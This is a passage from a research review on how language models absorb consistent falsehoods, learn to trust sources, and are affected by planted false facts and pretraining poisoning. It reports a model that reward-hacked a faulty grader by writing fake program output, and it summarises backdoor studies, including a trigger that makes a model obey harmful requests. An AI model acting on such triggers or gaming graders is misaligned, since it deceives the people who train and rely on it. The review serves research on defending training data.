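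This would be expected if scattered errors cancel out and consistent ones don't, but Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. Their data also give reason to doubt that shared falsehoods on the web are the main cause. A falsehood that dominated the web should mislead both Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B, but of the questions on which Qwen made a consistent error, Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

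Random and systematic errors also have different effects in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with a grader that sometimes made mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the models mostly just learned more slowly. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. In one study they describe, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors.

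The parallel is closest for post-training, where human or automated graders who always accept B could do more damage than graders who make more mistakes, but at random. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so a model can't discover which errors are rewarded and produce more of them. A consistent falsehood's influence then depends on how often it appears in the text, without the runaway growth seen in reinforcement learning.

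### Dogma and the facts around it

Dogma is usually coherent. If an outlet always takes its government's side, a model can learn to predict what the outlet would say about events the model has never seen. Krestnikov's results suggest that little in training protects a model against such an outlet except the number of honest documents that contradict it.

But real falsehoods conflict with other things people write about. A false account of a battle may clash with hospital records, satellite images and the later movements of both armies. A model that learns the account will predict those documents badly, so training should favour the truth. Krestnikov's main corpora exclude this effect because nothing else in them depends on the answer to any one problem.

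Two of the smaller experiments bear on this objection. In one, the false rules contradicted each other, with addition always one too high and subtraction always two too low. Pair accuracy was still 49.0%, so the contradiction didn't help the model favor the truth. Each false rule was easy to predict, and the model never had to reconcile them. In the other, Krestnikov added checks that linked a problem's answer to further calculations. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter one. Krestnikov didn't measure the probability shares here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Together, though, the results suggest that a conflict with other facts helps when the training text includes its consequences.

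Experiments on a much larger model also partly support the objection. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false claims of varying plausibility. When challenged, the model tended to abandon claims that contradicted basic science or history. It mostly kept claims about recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, both when instructed to reason from first principles and when debating another model. The model had already finished its normal training, so for many of these claims the new training had to overwrite something it had already learned. A model trained on both the truth and the falsehood from the start might behave differently.

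Many dogmatic claims are more like the golfer example than a false law of physics. There may be few other documents about who fired first in a border clash, and an outlet can publish invented witnesses and background that fit its version, much as Slocum and colleagues did with their synthetic documents.

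## Whether a learner can find out which sources to trust

When few other documents address a claim, a learner can still consider its source. A source with a good record on questions the learner can check deserves some trust on questions the learner can't. But the evidence the learner uses to check that record may also be slanted.

### A slightly biased yardstick

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model a Bayesian learner that judges sources against its own reasoning. It reads about one issue after another, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never finds out the true answers. On each issue it has a report from a source and its own rough judgement, which it wrongly assumes is unbiased.

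Two numbers describe a source. Its accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the answer that one political side prefers, which in the basic model is unrelated to the truth. The learner's own judgement has an accuracy *a* and a bias *b*, defined in the same way. If every quantity has a variance of one, then

report = α × truth + β × ideology + noise,

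judgement = a × truth + b × ideology + noise,

and the correlation between the two is

ρ = aα + bβ.

In the simplest case, the learner knows *a* and never sees which answer each side prefers. Because it takes *b* to be zero, it attributes the whole correlation to accuracy and infers

trust = ρ / a = α + (b/a)β.

If *b* is exactly zero, trust equals the source's true accuracy. Even a learner with poor judgement can then find out which sources are good, because the noise averages out over many issues. If *b* is not zero, the error is (b/a)β, which can be large even when *b* is tiny, provided *a* is also small.

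Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The truth then explains 1% of the variation in the learner's judgement, and ideology explains 0.25%.

| Source | Accuracy α | Bias β | Correlation with the learner's judgement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| Slanted towards the learner's side | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.65 |
| Slanted towards the other side | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.025 | −0.25 |
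| Dogmatic, on the learner's side | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

The learner trusts the slanted source more than a neutral source that is three times as accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a learner who can follow only one source picks the one it trusts most, so this learner would pick the slanted one and give its reports more than three times the weight they deserve. If *b* were as large as *a*, the dogmatic source would get a trust of 1, higher than any neutral source that is less than perfect. (A sufficient condition in their proof is that a source's accuracy and bias add up to at most 1. The slanted source here exceeds that, but one with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 meets the condition and also gets 0.65.)

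Learning trust in this way is slow. After *n* issues, the learner knows a correlation to within about 1/√n, and dividing by a = 0.1 makes the uncertainty ten times larger. After 10,000 issues, its estimate of a source's accuracy would still be uncertain by about 0.1, too imprecise to distinguish 0.60 from 0.65. The formula therefore gives the level of trust the learner would reach with unlimited data.

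In the model, the learner's trust in each source stays the same even if it can see which answer each side prefers. The learner sees that its own judgement correlates with one side's answers and concludes that this side tends to be right. In the example, it comes to believe that the truth correlates at b/a = 0.5 with that side's answers. The neutral source then appears to have a bias of −0.35, and the slanted source's bias appears to be 0.66 instead of 0.9.

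Reading a wider range of sources may not help either. Gentzkow and colleagues consider three noiseless sources, one neutral and two with equal and opposite biases. In this version, the learner is also unsure how accurate its own judgement is. In one example, two learners have b/a = 0.5 in opposite directions, and the slanted sources have biases of 0.9 and −0.9. If each learner follows only one source, both choose the neutral one and agree. If they read all three, each can blend the reports to fit its own judgement better than the neutral source does, and their expected disagreement rises from 0 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With biases of 0.6 and −0.6, learners who follow only one source choose the slanted source on their own side, and reading all three lowers their expected disagreement from about 0.35 to 0.2.

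The results still hold if the learner allows for a small bias in itself instead of being certain of its own neutrality. A learner that trusted nothing to begin with could never tell whether a source was perfectly accurate, worthless or always wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues add that the learner could judge other sources against any source it believes from the start, such as a parent, the Bible or scientists, rather than against its own reasoning.

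### Learning which tag to believe

A language model has no judgement independent of its training data, so its most natural standard for new text is the text it has already learned from. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model absorb more from sources that have been reliable so far.

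The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. A "definition" linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The first stage of training mixed definitions with questions and answers about the aliases. After one tag, the definitions always agreed with the answers. For example, if the definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". After the other tag, the definitions were always wrong. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. They then asked the model about the new aliases.

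The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered better when a new definition had the reliable tag. All the new definitions were correct and the tags had no meaning of their own, so nothing in the second stage rewarded treating them differently. The difference must have come from the first stage. The training loss on the definitions was also almost the same for both tags, so the model learned to reproduce both kinds about equally well but relied more on those tagged reliable when answering. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without anyone designing the training to do so.

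The effect weakened as the tags became less informative, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. More worryingly, when one tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its occasional false definitions more than the true definitions from the mostly unreliable tag. This happened even though the training data included questions and answers that contradicted those false definitions.

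The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because the task requires facts about the people, and small models have learned fewer such facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image-recognition network, so it doesn't depend on large-scale pretraining or on language.

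The main proposed explanation involves the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition and the questions about its alias push in similar directions, a training step on the definition also improves the answers. Training on small batches tends to favour parameters for which different examples push in similar directions. In the first stage, this alignment does less harm for reliable definitions than for unreliable ones, because only the reliable ones help with the answers. New definitions with the reliable tag would then also push in similar directions to the questions about their aliases.

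The researchers measured the gradients of definitions that the model had not yet trained on and found that alignment was indeed higher after the reliable tag. The effect also weakened with larger batches, as the explanation predicts, and nearly disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. But the model's answers also got worse overall with large batches, so the batch-size result is hard to interpret. It is also unclear what produces the alignment.

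The model probably doesn't remember which tag a definition had and take this into account when it answers, because a probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations during a question, although it could when the researchers put the alias before the tag. If trust acts only while the model is learning, the model may keep no usable record of where a claim came from, in which case it can't reconsider the claim if the source later turns out to be unreliable.

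One result doesn't fit. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. When the researchers combined both stages into a single run, the model again did better with the reliable tag. They don't know why. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to give extra weight to the reliable one. In that case, a dogmatic outlet could avoid being discounted by publishing under a new name.

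### Formal text and the majority

Ordinary documents don't have such tags, but they differ in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 people, with five facts in each biography. They presented one version in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in another style. After training Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they counted how often the model gave each style's version the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

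The model preferred newspaper style to novels in 63.9% of cases and to social media in 60.7%. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%, and had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. These averages cover large differences between facts, and the preference for newspapers over novels was 80.1% on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. That preference was just as strong overall (64.8%) when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching styles. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models tested in Chinese scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

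Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added texts that named no newspaper, most of which supported the first group's version. For the others, the model saw only one text from each group. The model still preferred the first group's version for these people. This preference was stronger when the support had been more lopsided, and absent when the support had been equal. The model also came to prefer the better-supported group when the groups differed only in whether an issue's volume number was above or below 1,000.

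The people in these texts don't exist, so neither version was true. The model learned to prefer the newspapers that agreed with most of the other text. The majority plays the same role here as the learner's own reasoning does in the theory, and a slanted majority would distort trust in the same way.

The preference for newspapers was also easy to change. It disappeared when Li and colleagues added evidence that supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model preferred novels when the evidence favoured them by nine to one. This supports their explanation, although they didn't experiment on pretraining itself, where models would have acquired the original preference.

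### When credibility makes no difference

These experiments gave the model two versions of the facts to choose between, whereas Slocum and colleagues gave it only one. In their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, the AI-written news articles, textbooks and papers all support the same false claim, and the only other training text is an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They tested credibility by rewriting the documents. One version named only real, well-known people and institutions, another used invented but believable ones, and a third had none. The model came to believe the claims equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. Before training, Llama 3.3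 70B rated the documents on most topics as highly artificial, but it still learned from them.

The fine-tuned models did much more than repeat the false claims. When the right answer to a question depended on a claim that the question didn't mention, they usually reasoned from what they had learned. For example, one claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

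Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They instructed it to look for contradictions, and it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens. It reversed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

Two other ways of inserting a claim produced shallower beliefs. When challenged, models abandoned claims they had been given only in a prompt. Editing the stored link between two concepts, such as cake baking and 350°F, usually changed one aspect of the claim without producing a coherent belief.

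Whether a claim took hold depended mainly on how plausible it already was to the model. The researchers sorted the claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- conceivable but false events from before that date
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
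- egregious errors, such as an inverse cube law of gravity

The egregious claims, which the model tended to abandon when challenged, also had the least effect on practical tasks. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

In a stricter internal test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then trained a probe specifically to tell them apart. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probe may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents, so this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe caught.

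These results probably differ from those of Krasheninnikov and Li because of the training data. A preference of around 60 to 40 between competing versions is easy to miss when every fine-tuning document asserts the same falsehood. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, the tags also perfectly predicted reliability, and the model had thousands of examples from which to learn this. Slocum and colleagues' documents named respected institutions, but the model had no such examples from which to learn that those names indicated reliability.

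The method may also exaggerate how readily models accept claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, 20 of them with implanted false facts. Their activations carried strong traces of the fine-tuning topic even on unrelated text, so such models may poorly represent models trained in the usual way. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces. Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into theirs, which partly answers the objection.

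### Labels that say a text is false

Developers could label false text as false, which is a more direct signal than style or reputation. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. One version also listed which parts of the document were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the notices and identified the documents as false.

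Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with Qwen3 8B. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with strongly worded warnings that none of it was true. After training, the model identified the claim as fictional in 22% of its answers, the same rate as when it was trained on the documents without warnings. Over four sets of claims, the average was about 9% with warnings and 15% without. Most of that gap comes from one set with a wide margin of error, so the warnings didn't help but probably did no harm either.

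Models handle such information better when it is in their prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed false claims more often when the prompt attributed them to a more credible source or one said to have a better record. Claims presented as the output of a lookup tool influenced models particularly strongly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. When a source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Google's Gemma followed the source's wrong answers rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

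Models don't always ignore a source they should distrust, even when it appears in their prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from one reliable and one unreliable source, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Newer models may do better.

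*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. The biased learner in Gentzkow and colleagues' model misjudges its sources. The models trained on labelled falsehoods could judge the documents correctly but didn't use that ability during training.

Log loss partly explains why a model can learn a claim despite a warning attached to it. The warning is only a few sentences long, while the document may repeat the claim in every paragraph, and each repetition trains the model to predict it. The model could in principle learn to predict the claim only after a warning, just as an ideal predictor would learn which claims follow a particular masthead. But if no fine-tuning document without a warning denies the claim, the loss doesn't penalise the model for also stating it in answers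 where there is no warning.

Some methods do keep a model from believing text that is labeled false. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that included a statement that certain claims were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. After they removed the instruction, the model no longer held any of the beliefs. They suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective, although it completely prevented belief in the egregious claims.

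Penman instead changed the training updates. A small added network learned to adjust each gradient so that the trained model would answer like one that had been told the text was fictional. With this network, Qwen3 8B learned the content of new, unlabelled documents and identified it as fictional about nine times in ten. It continued to do so when further training pushed it back towards the claims, and its scores on general tests didn't fall. One researcher tested this on one fairly small model, but the result suggests that a model can store a claim together with the information that it is false, though ordinary training doesn't reliably produce that result.

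These findings matter for news reports that quote propaganda to refute it. A model might learn the quoted claim better than the refutation, especially if the report repeats the claim often and says only briefly that it is false. A good fact-check is less risky than the labelled documents in these experiments because it also explains what really happened, which gives the model a competing answer.

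### When learned trust protects a model and when it misleads

When a learner trusts sources that agree with the majority, the effect depends on how large the dogmatic source is. Suppose a learner sees many questions like the one in the running example and scores documents by how often they give the majority answer. Honest documents are right 80% of the time, while the dogmatic source always gives the answer that flatters its government, which is true for half of the questions.

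| Dogmatic source's share | Honest documents that match the majority | Dogmatic documents that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 100% |

When the dogmatic source has a 10% share, the majority is right on every question, and the learner correctly rates honest writers as more reliable. At 40%, most documents give the flattering answer even where it is false. The dogmatic source then looks perfectly reliable because it always matches the majority, while honest documents match it only half the time. Learned trust therefore strengthens whichever side is already ahead. It could help a model discount a small dogmatic source on questions where that source dominates, but it could also spread a large source's influence to questions where honest documents are in the majority.

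Giving each outlet one vote, however much it publishes, would stop a prolific source from winning through volume. The guarantees for grouped sources depend on this kind of counting. Ordinary training has no such rule, and its gradients reflect how much text each source contributes.

A source with a mixed record, such as an outlet that is dogmatic only about one war, will still agree with the majority most of the time. If the model learns a single level of trust for the whole outlet, that trust will extend to its war coverage. The experiment with the 95% reliable tag suggests that this could happen even when other training text contradicts the outlet on that point. The preference for formal text could worsen the problem if the people who contradict the outlet mostly post on social media.

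The order of training might matter too. If a slanted source dominated a model's early training data, honest sources would look unreliable later, and the model might learn less from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misconceptions could similarly poison a model by making false sources look consistent with the rest of the data. Their two-stage experiment shows that early training can affect how much a model learns from later text. But the effect was small, and Li and colleagues erased and then reversed an existing preference with new evidence. A model's early trust in slanted sources could therefore plausibly become entrenched, but none of these studies has demonstrated this with a slanted corpus followed by an honest one.

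Gentzkow and colleagues' formula suggests that a better yardstick would help more than a wider range of sources. If the learner's bias stays at 0.05 but its accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its trust in the slanted source falls from 0.65 to 0.29, while its trust in the neutral source stays at 0.60. For a language model, a better yardstick could be facts that can be checked without trusting any outlet, such as calculations, measurements and predictions that later proved right or wrong. These checks have to cover the subjects on which the source is slanted, because an outlet can report football scores correctly and still slant its coverage of a war.

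## How the share and the amount of slanted text change the outcome

Suppose a dogmatic outlet supplies 1% of a corpus, and the developer then adds text from other sources amounting to twenty times the original corpus. The outlet's share falls to about 0.05%, but the number of its documents stays the same. The model would now learn less from the outlet if the outlet's influence depends on its share, but not if it depends on the number of documents, and experiments seem to support both possibilities. Their results also conflict on whether the effect grows smoothly or appears suddenly at a threshold.

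### A fixed number of documents

The best evidence that the number matters is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models read over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while writing normally elsewhere, but the effect didn't appear with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

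The result also held when the researchers kept the model size fixed and gave the two smaller models half or double the usual amount of text. This check mattered because larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. The outcome again depended on the number of triggered examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

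Further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, varied the share of triggered examples from 0.1% to 5%. Whether the model learned the behaviour again depended mainly on how many triggered examples it was trained on. It needed somewhat more when each training batch contained many of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate gradient steps.

All of these experiments diluted the planted text with material unrelated to the trigger. Ordinary web pages don't contain the trigger phrase, so they never show the model a normal continuation after it. The fine-tuning runs also included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, but always in the same number as the triggered examples. The extra data consisted of harmless instructions. By contrast, a larger corpus will probably contain more documents that contradict a false claim about a war.

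### Preferences between companies

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a slanted source. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model preferred new statements favouring the promoted company to the same statements with the names swapped. The smallest model did so 55.3% of the time when trained without slanted passages, 58.3% when they made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%.

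Graf and colleagues varied the share of slanted text in the training data, but the absolute amount explains their results better. Every model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, the 709-million-parameter model got about eleven times as much slanted text as the smallest one. The table uses this to estimate how many slanted tokens each model was trained on.

| Model size | Share of slanted text | Slanted tokens (approximate) | Rise in preference, in percentage points |
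|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 |

When two models were trained on similar amounts of slanted text, their preferences shifted by similar amounts, although the slanted share of the training data was ten times larger for one than for the other. The effect grew smoothly and then levelled off at around 20 points. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share, but it fits what Souly and colleagues found with triggers. Web text mentions Boeing and Airbus constantly, but it may contain few direct statements about which company pilots prefer. Nobody counted how many passages in the corpus expressed the opposite preference.

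Post-training removed much of this effect, and more of it in larger models. At the 0.1% share, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, but only 4% at 709 million parameters and 14% at 1.3 billion. In the largest model, the remaining shift was two to three points regardless of the share. That is small enough to be partly noise, because each company pair had only 20 test comparisons.

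The form of the passages mattered too. Plain text without speaker labels shifted the preferences of pretrained models about as much as text formatted as dialogue. After post-training, the plain text no longer had an effect on the two largest models, but passages in question-and-answer form still shifted their preferences by two to three points. This is mildly reassuring, since most propaganda is ordinary prose.

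Zhang, Rando and colleagues' earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), gives more reason for concern. They found that a trigger that makes a model output gibberish survived post-training even when the planted text made up only 0.001% of tokens. They also planted comparisons of products and of facts, which biased the models' answers for all users without a trigger. Souly and colleagues, who didn't test persistence themselves, describe the evidence on it as inconclusive.

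### Facts that appear thousands of times and still don't stick

In other experiments, models learned almost nothing from text that was repeated many times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into educational web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birth city. The biographies made up a share *r* of the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when *r* was between 0.1 and 0.25, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 0.3. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, still had near-zero accuracy when *r* was 0.3 but reached 80% at 0.4.

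Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long and the larger one four times as long. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's, but both models still scored near zero. The invented people appear nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicted these facts. A model can therefore fail to learn a claim that appears thousands of times in its training data, even when nothing there contradicts it.

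Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose a birth year is equally likely to be any of 100 years. Storing it takes about 6.6 bits and reduces the loss by the same amount each time the year comes up. Each stored bit therefore reduces the average loss per token by an amount equal to the fact's frequency in the training text. If the fact comes up once in 100 million tokens, that is 0.00000001 bits per token. If using that bit to predict ordinary web text would reduce the loss twice as much, the ideal model leaves the fact out.

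The transition is abrupt because all facts with the same frequency become worth storing at the same point. Longer training doesn't help, since repeating the whole mixture leaves each fact's frequency unchanged.

Larger models have a lower threshold. They have already captured the most useful patterns in ordinary text, so an extra bit spent there saves less. If the loss on web text falls with model size *M* as M^(−α), the saving from one more unit of capacity falls as M^(−α−1), and the threshold frequency should do the same:

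f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the observed exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Tests on the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a similar pattern for real facts, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data.

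This frequency law also implies that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant when models and corpora grow together. The number of times a fact must appear is the threshold frequency multiplied by the corpus size, so if the corpus grows in proportion to *M*, that number changes as M^(−0.152). Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would then lower the required number by about 37%, even though the required share falls by more than 95%. On the scale of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a 37% decrease is hard to distinguish from no change.

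The law predicts that, at a fixed model size, doubling the corpus should double the number of documents required, so it doesn't explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number stayed constant in this case too. Perhaps their models were never near the threshold. The models had to learn one short rule, "produce gibberish after this phrase", which helps predict hundreds of tokens in every document where it applies, though it helps less once the gibberish has begun and the model can see the pattern. Gu and colleagues' biographies contain more than a million separate facts, each of which helps predict only a few tokens.

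### Repetitive sources have an advantage

At a given share, a source that covers fewer facts repeats each one more often. Gu and colleagues used this to help models learn. With 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from them at shares low enough to preserve its general abilities. When they removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the model correctly completed 37% of the facts in the full set. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each one again appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

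Short statements also helped. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added one-line summaries giving only a name, birth date and occupation, without raising the overall share of biographical text. When the summaries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

A dogmatic outlet that repeats a few short claims does much the same thing unintentionally. It could exceed the threshold for a small model, even when the model would learn very little about any one subject from an encyclopedia with the same share of the data, because the encyclopedia's text is spread over a million subjects. The outlet's advantage should shrink as models grow, because the threshold falls and the model can also learn rarer facts from the encyclopedia.

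Repetitive text is less harmful in some ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much junk text interferes with learning from useful text. One eighth of their training tokens came from useful biographies, each seen 100 times, and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of which the model saw at most once. The model stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge than it did without the junk. Even when it saw each useful biography 300 times, it stored three times less than a model that saw each one 100 times without junk.

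When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 biographies, it did no harm, because the model could learn them once and they took up little capacity. A dogmatic source is also easy to predict, so it should do little damage to a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects. Its harm comes on the questions where it contradicts other sources. Scattered nonsense, by contrast, can crowd out other knowledge, but its errors rarely point to the same wrong answer.

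Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss of stored knowledge from 20-fold to twofold. A model trained on junk and marked useful text stored as much after 300 repetitions as a model trained on useful text alone stored after 100. The model had no advance information about the marker, so it must have learned to use it during training.

Later work partly confirms that labels help. Gao and colleagues added web addresses to their model's training text, and it matched a standard model with a third less text. However, Higuchi and colleagues found that labels can hurt when a prompt is short and unlabelled.

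### How damage to the rest of the model grows

Planted text can also make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the researchers measured this in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted documents contained a trigger followed by random characters or by a switch into French. If ε is their share of the tokens, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text (perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss) was roughly

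Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where the exponent *a* wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and the length of training.

If the loss is smooth, theory predicts a = 2. Ideal training on clean data ends at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero. Adding a small share ε of other text moves the minimum of the training loss by a distance proportional to ε. Near the clean minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε².

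In the running example, honest documents give B 20% of the time, and a dogmatic source with share *e* raises the ideal predictor's probability for B to 0.2 + 0.8e. The extra loss on honest documents is about 2e² when *e* is small. Raising the share from 1% to 10% increases that loss nearly ninetyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.017.

If damage always grew with the square of the share of planted text, very small shares would be almost harmless, because cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. With an exponent of 1.5, the same cut would reduce the damage to about a thirtieth, and with an exponent of 0.5, to only about a third.

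Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires some departure from smoothness, and suggest that it comes from rare features of the data. In their simplified model, the learner limits the influence of extreme examples with a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff retains more information from rare honest examples but lets each planted example do more harm. Extreme examples are rarer when the parameter *q* is larger.

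The outcome depends on how much honest data there is about each feature. If most features have only a few honest examples, a planted example that hits one of them overwhelms the honest ones and causes an error of about τ², whatever its share of the whole dataset. A fraction of features proportional to ε suffers this, so the total damage is roughly

τ^(−q) + ετ²,

where the first term is the information lost to the cutoff. The best cutoff balances the two terms, which gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If every feature has plenty of honest examples, they dilute the planted ones everywhere. Each feature then shifts by about ετ, the damage is the square of that shift plus the loss from the cutoff, and the exponent becomes 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 with scarce honest data and 1.5 with ample honest data.

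Applying this to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues propose that limited training time acts as the cutoff, because a model learns rare features last. A simpler possibility is that training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The slope isn't zero at that point, so the damage contains a term proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues argue that this can't explain the pattern in larger models, but over a narrow range of shares, the sum of the two terms can look like a fractional power of ε. They also measured general prediction, and a model could come to believe B firmly while its average loss hardly changed.

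### Counting only the documents that bear on the question

Halder and colleagues' distinction between scarce and ample honest data suggests a way to reconcile the other results. An ideal predictor's output depends on the share of B among texts that bear on the question in a given context, however small a part of the corpus those texts are. A unique trigger phrase is followed only by its planted continuation, so that continuation's share is 100%, and adding unrelated text doesn't change this. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern, so the number of examples would be decisive. On a contested question, honest documents lower B's share, and a larger corpus probably contains more of them.

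The table assumes 250 dogmatic documents that always give B and honest documents that give B 20% of the time. It shows what happens if the corpus becomes twenty times larger and honest coverage grows with it.

| Type of claim | Honest documents before | P(B) before | Honest documents after | P(B) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a unique trigger | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Obscure | 10 | 97% | 200 | 64% |
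| Contested | 200 | 64% | 4,000 | 25% |

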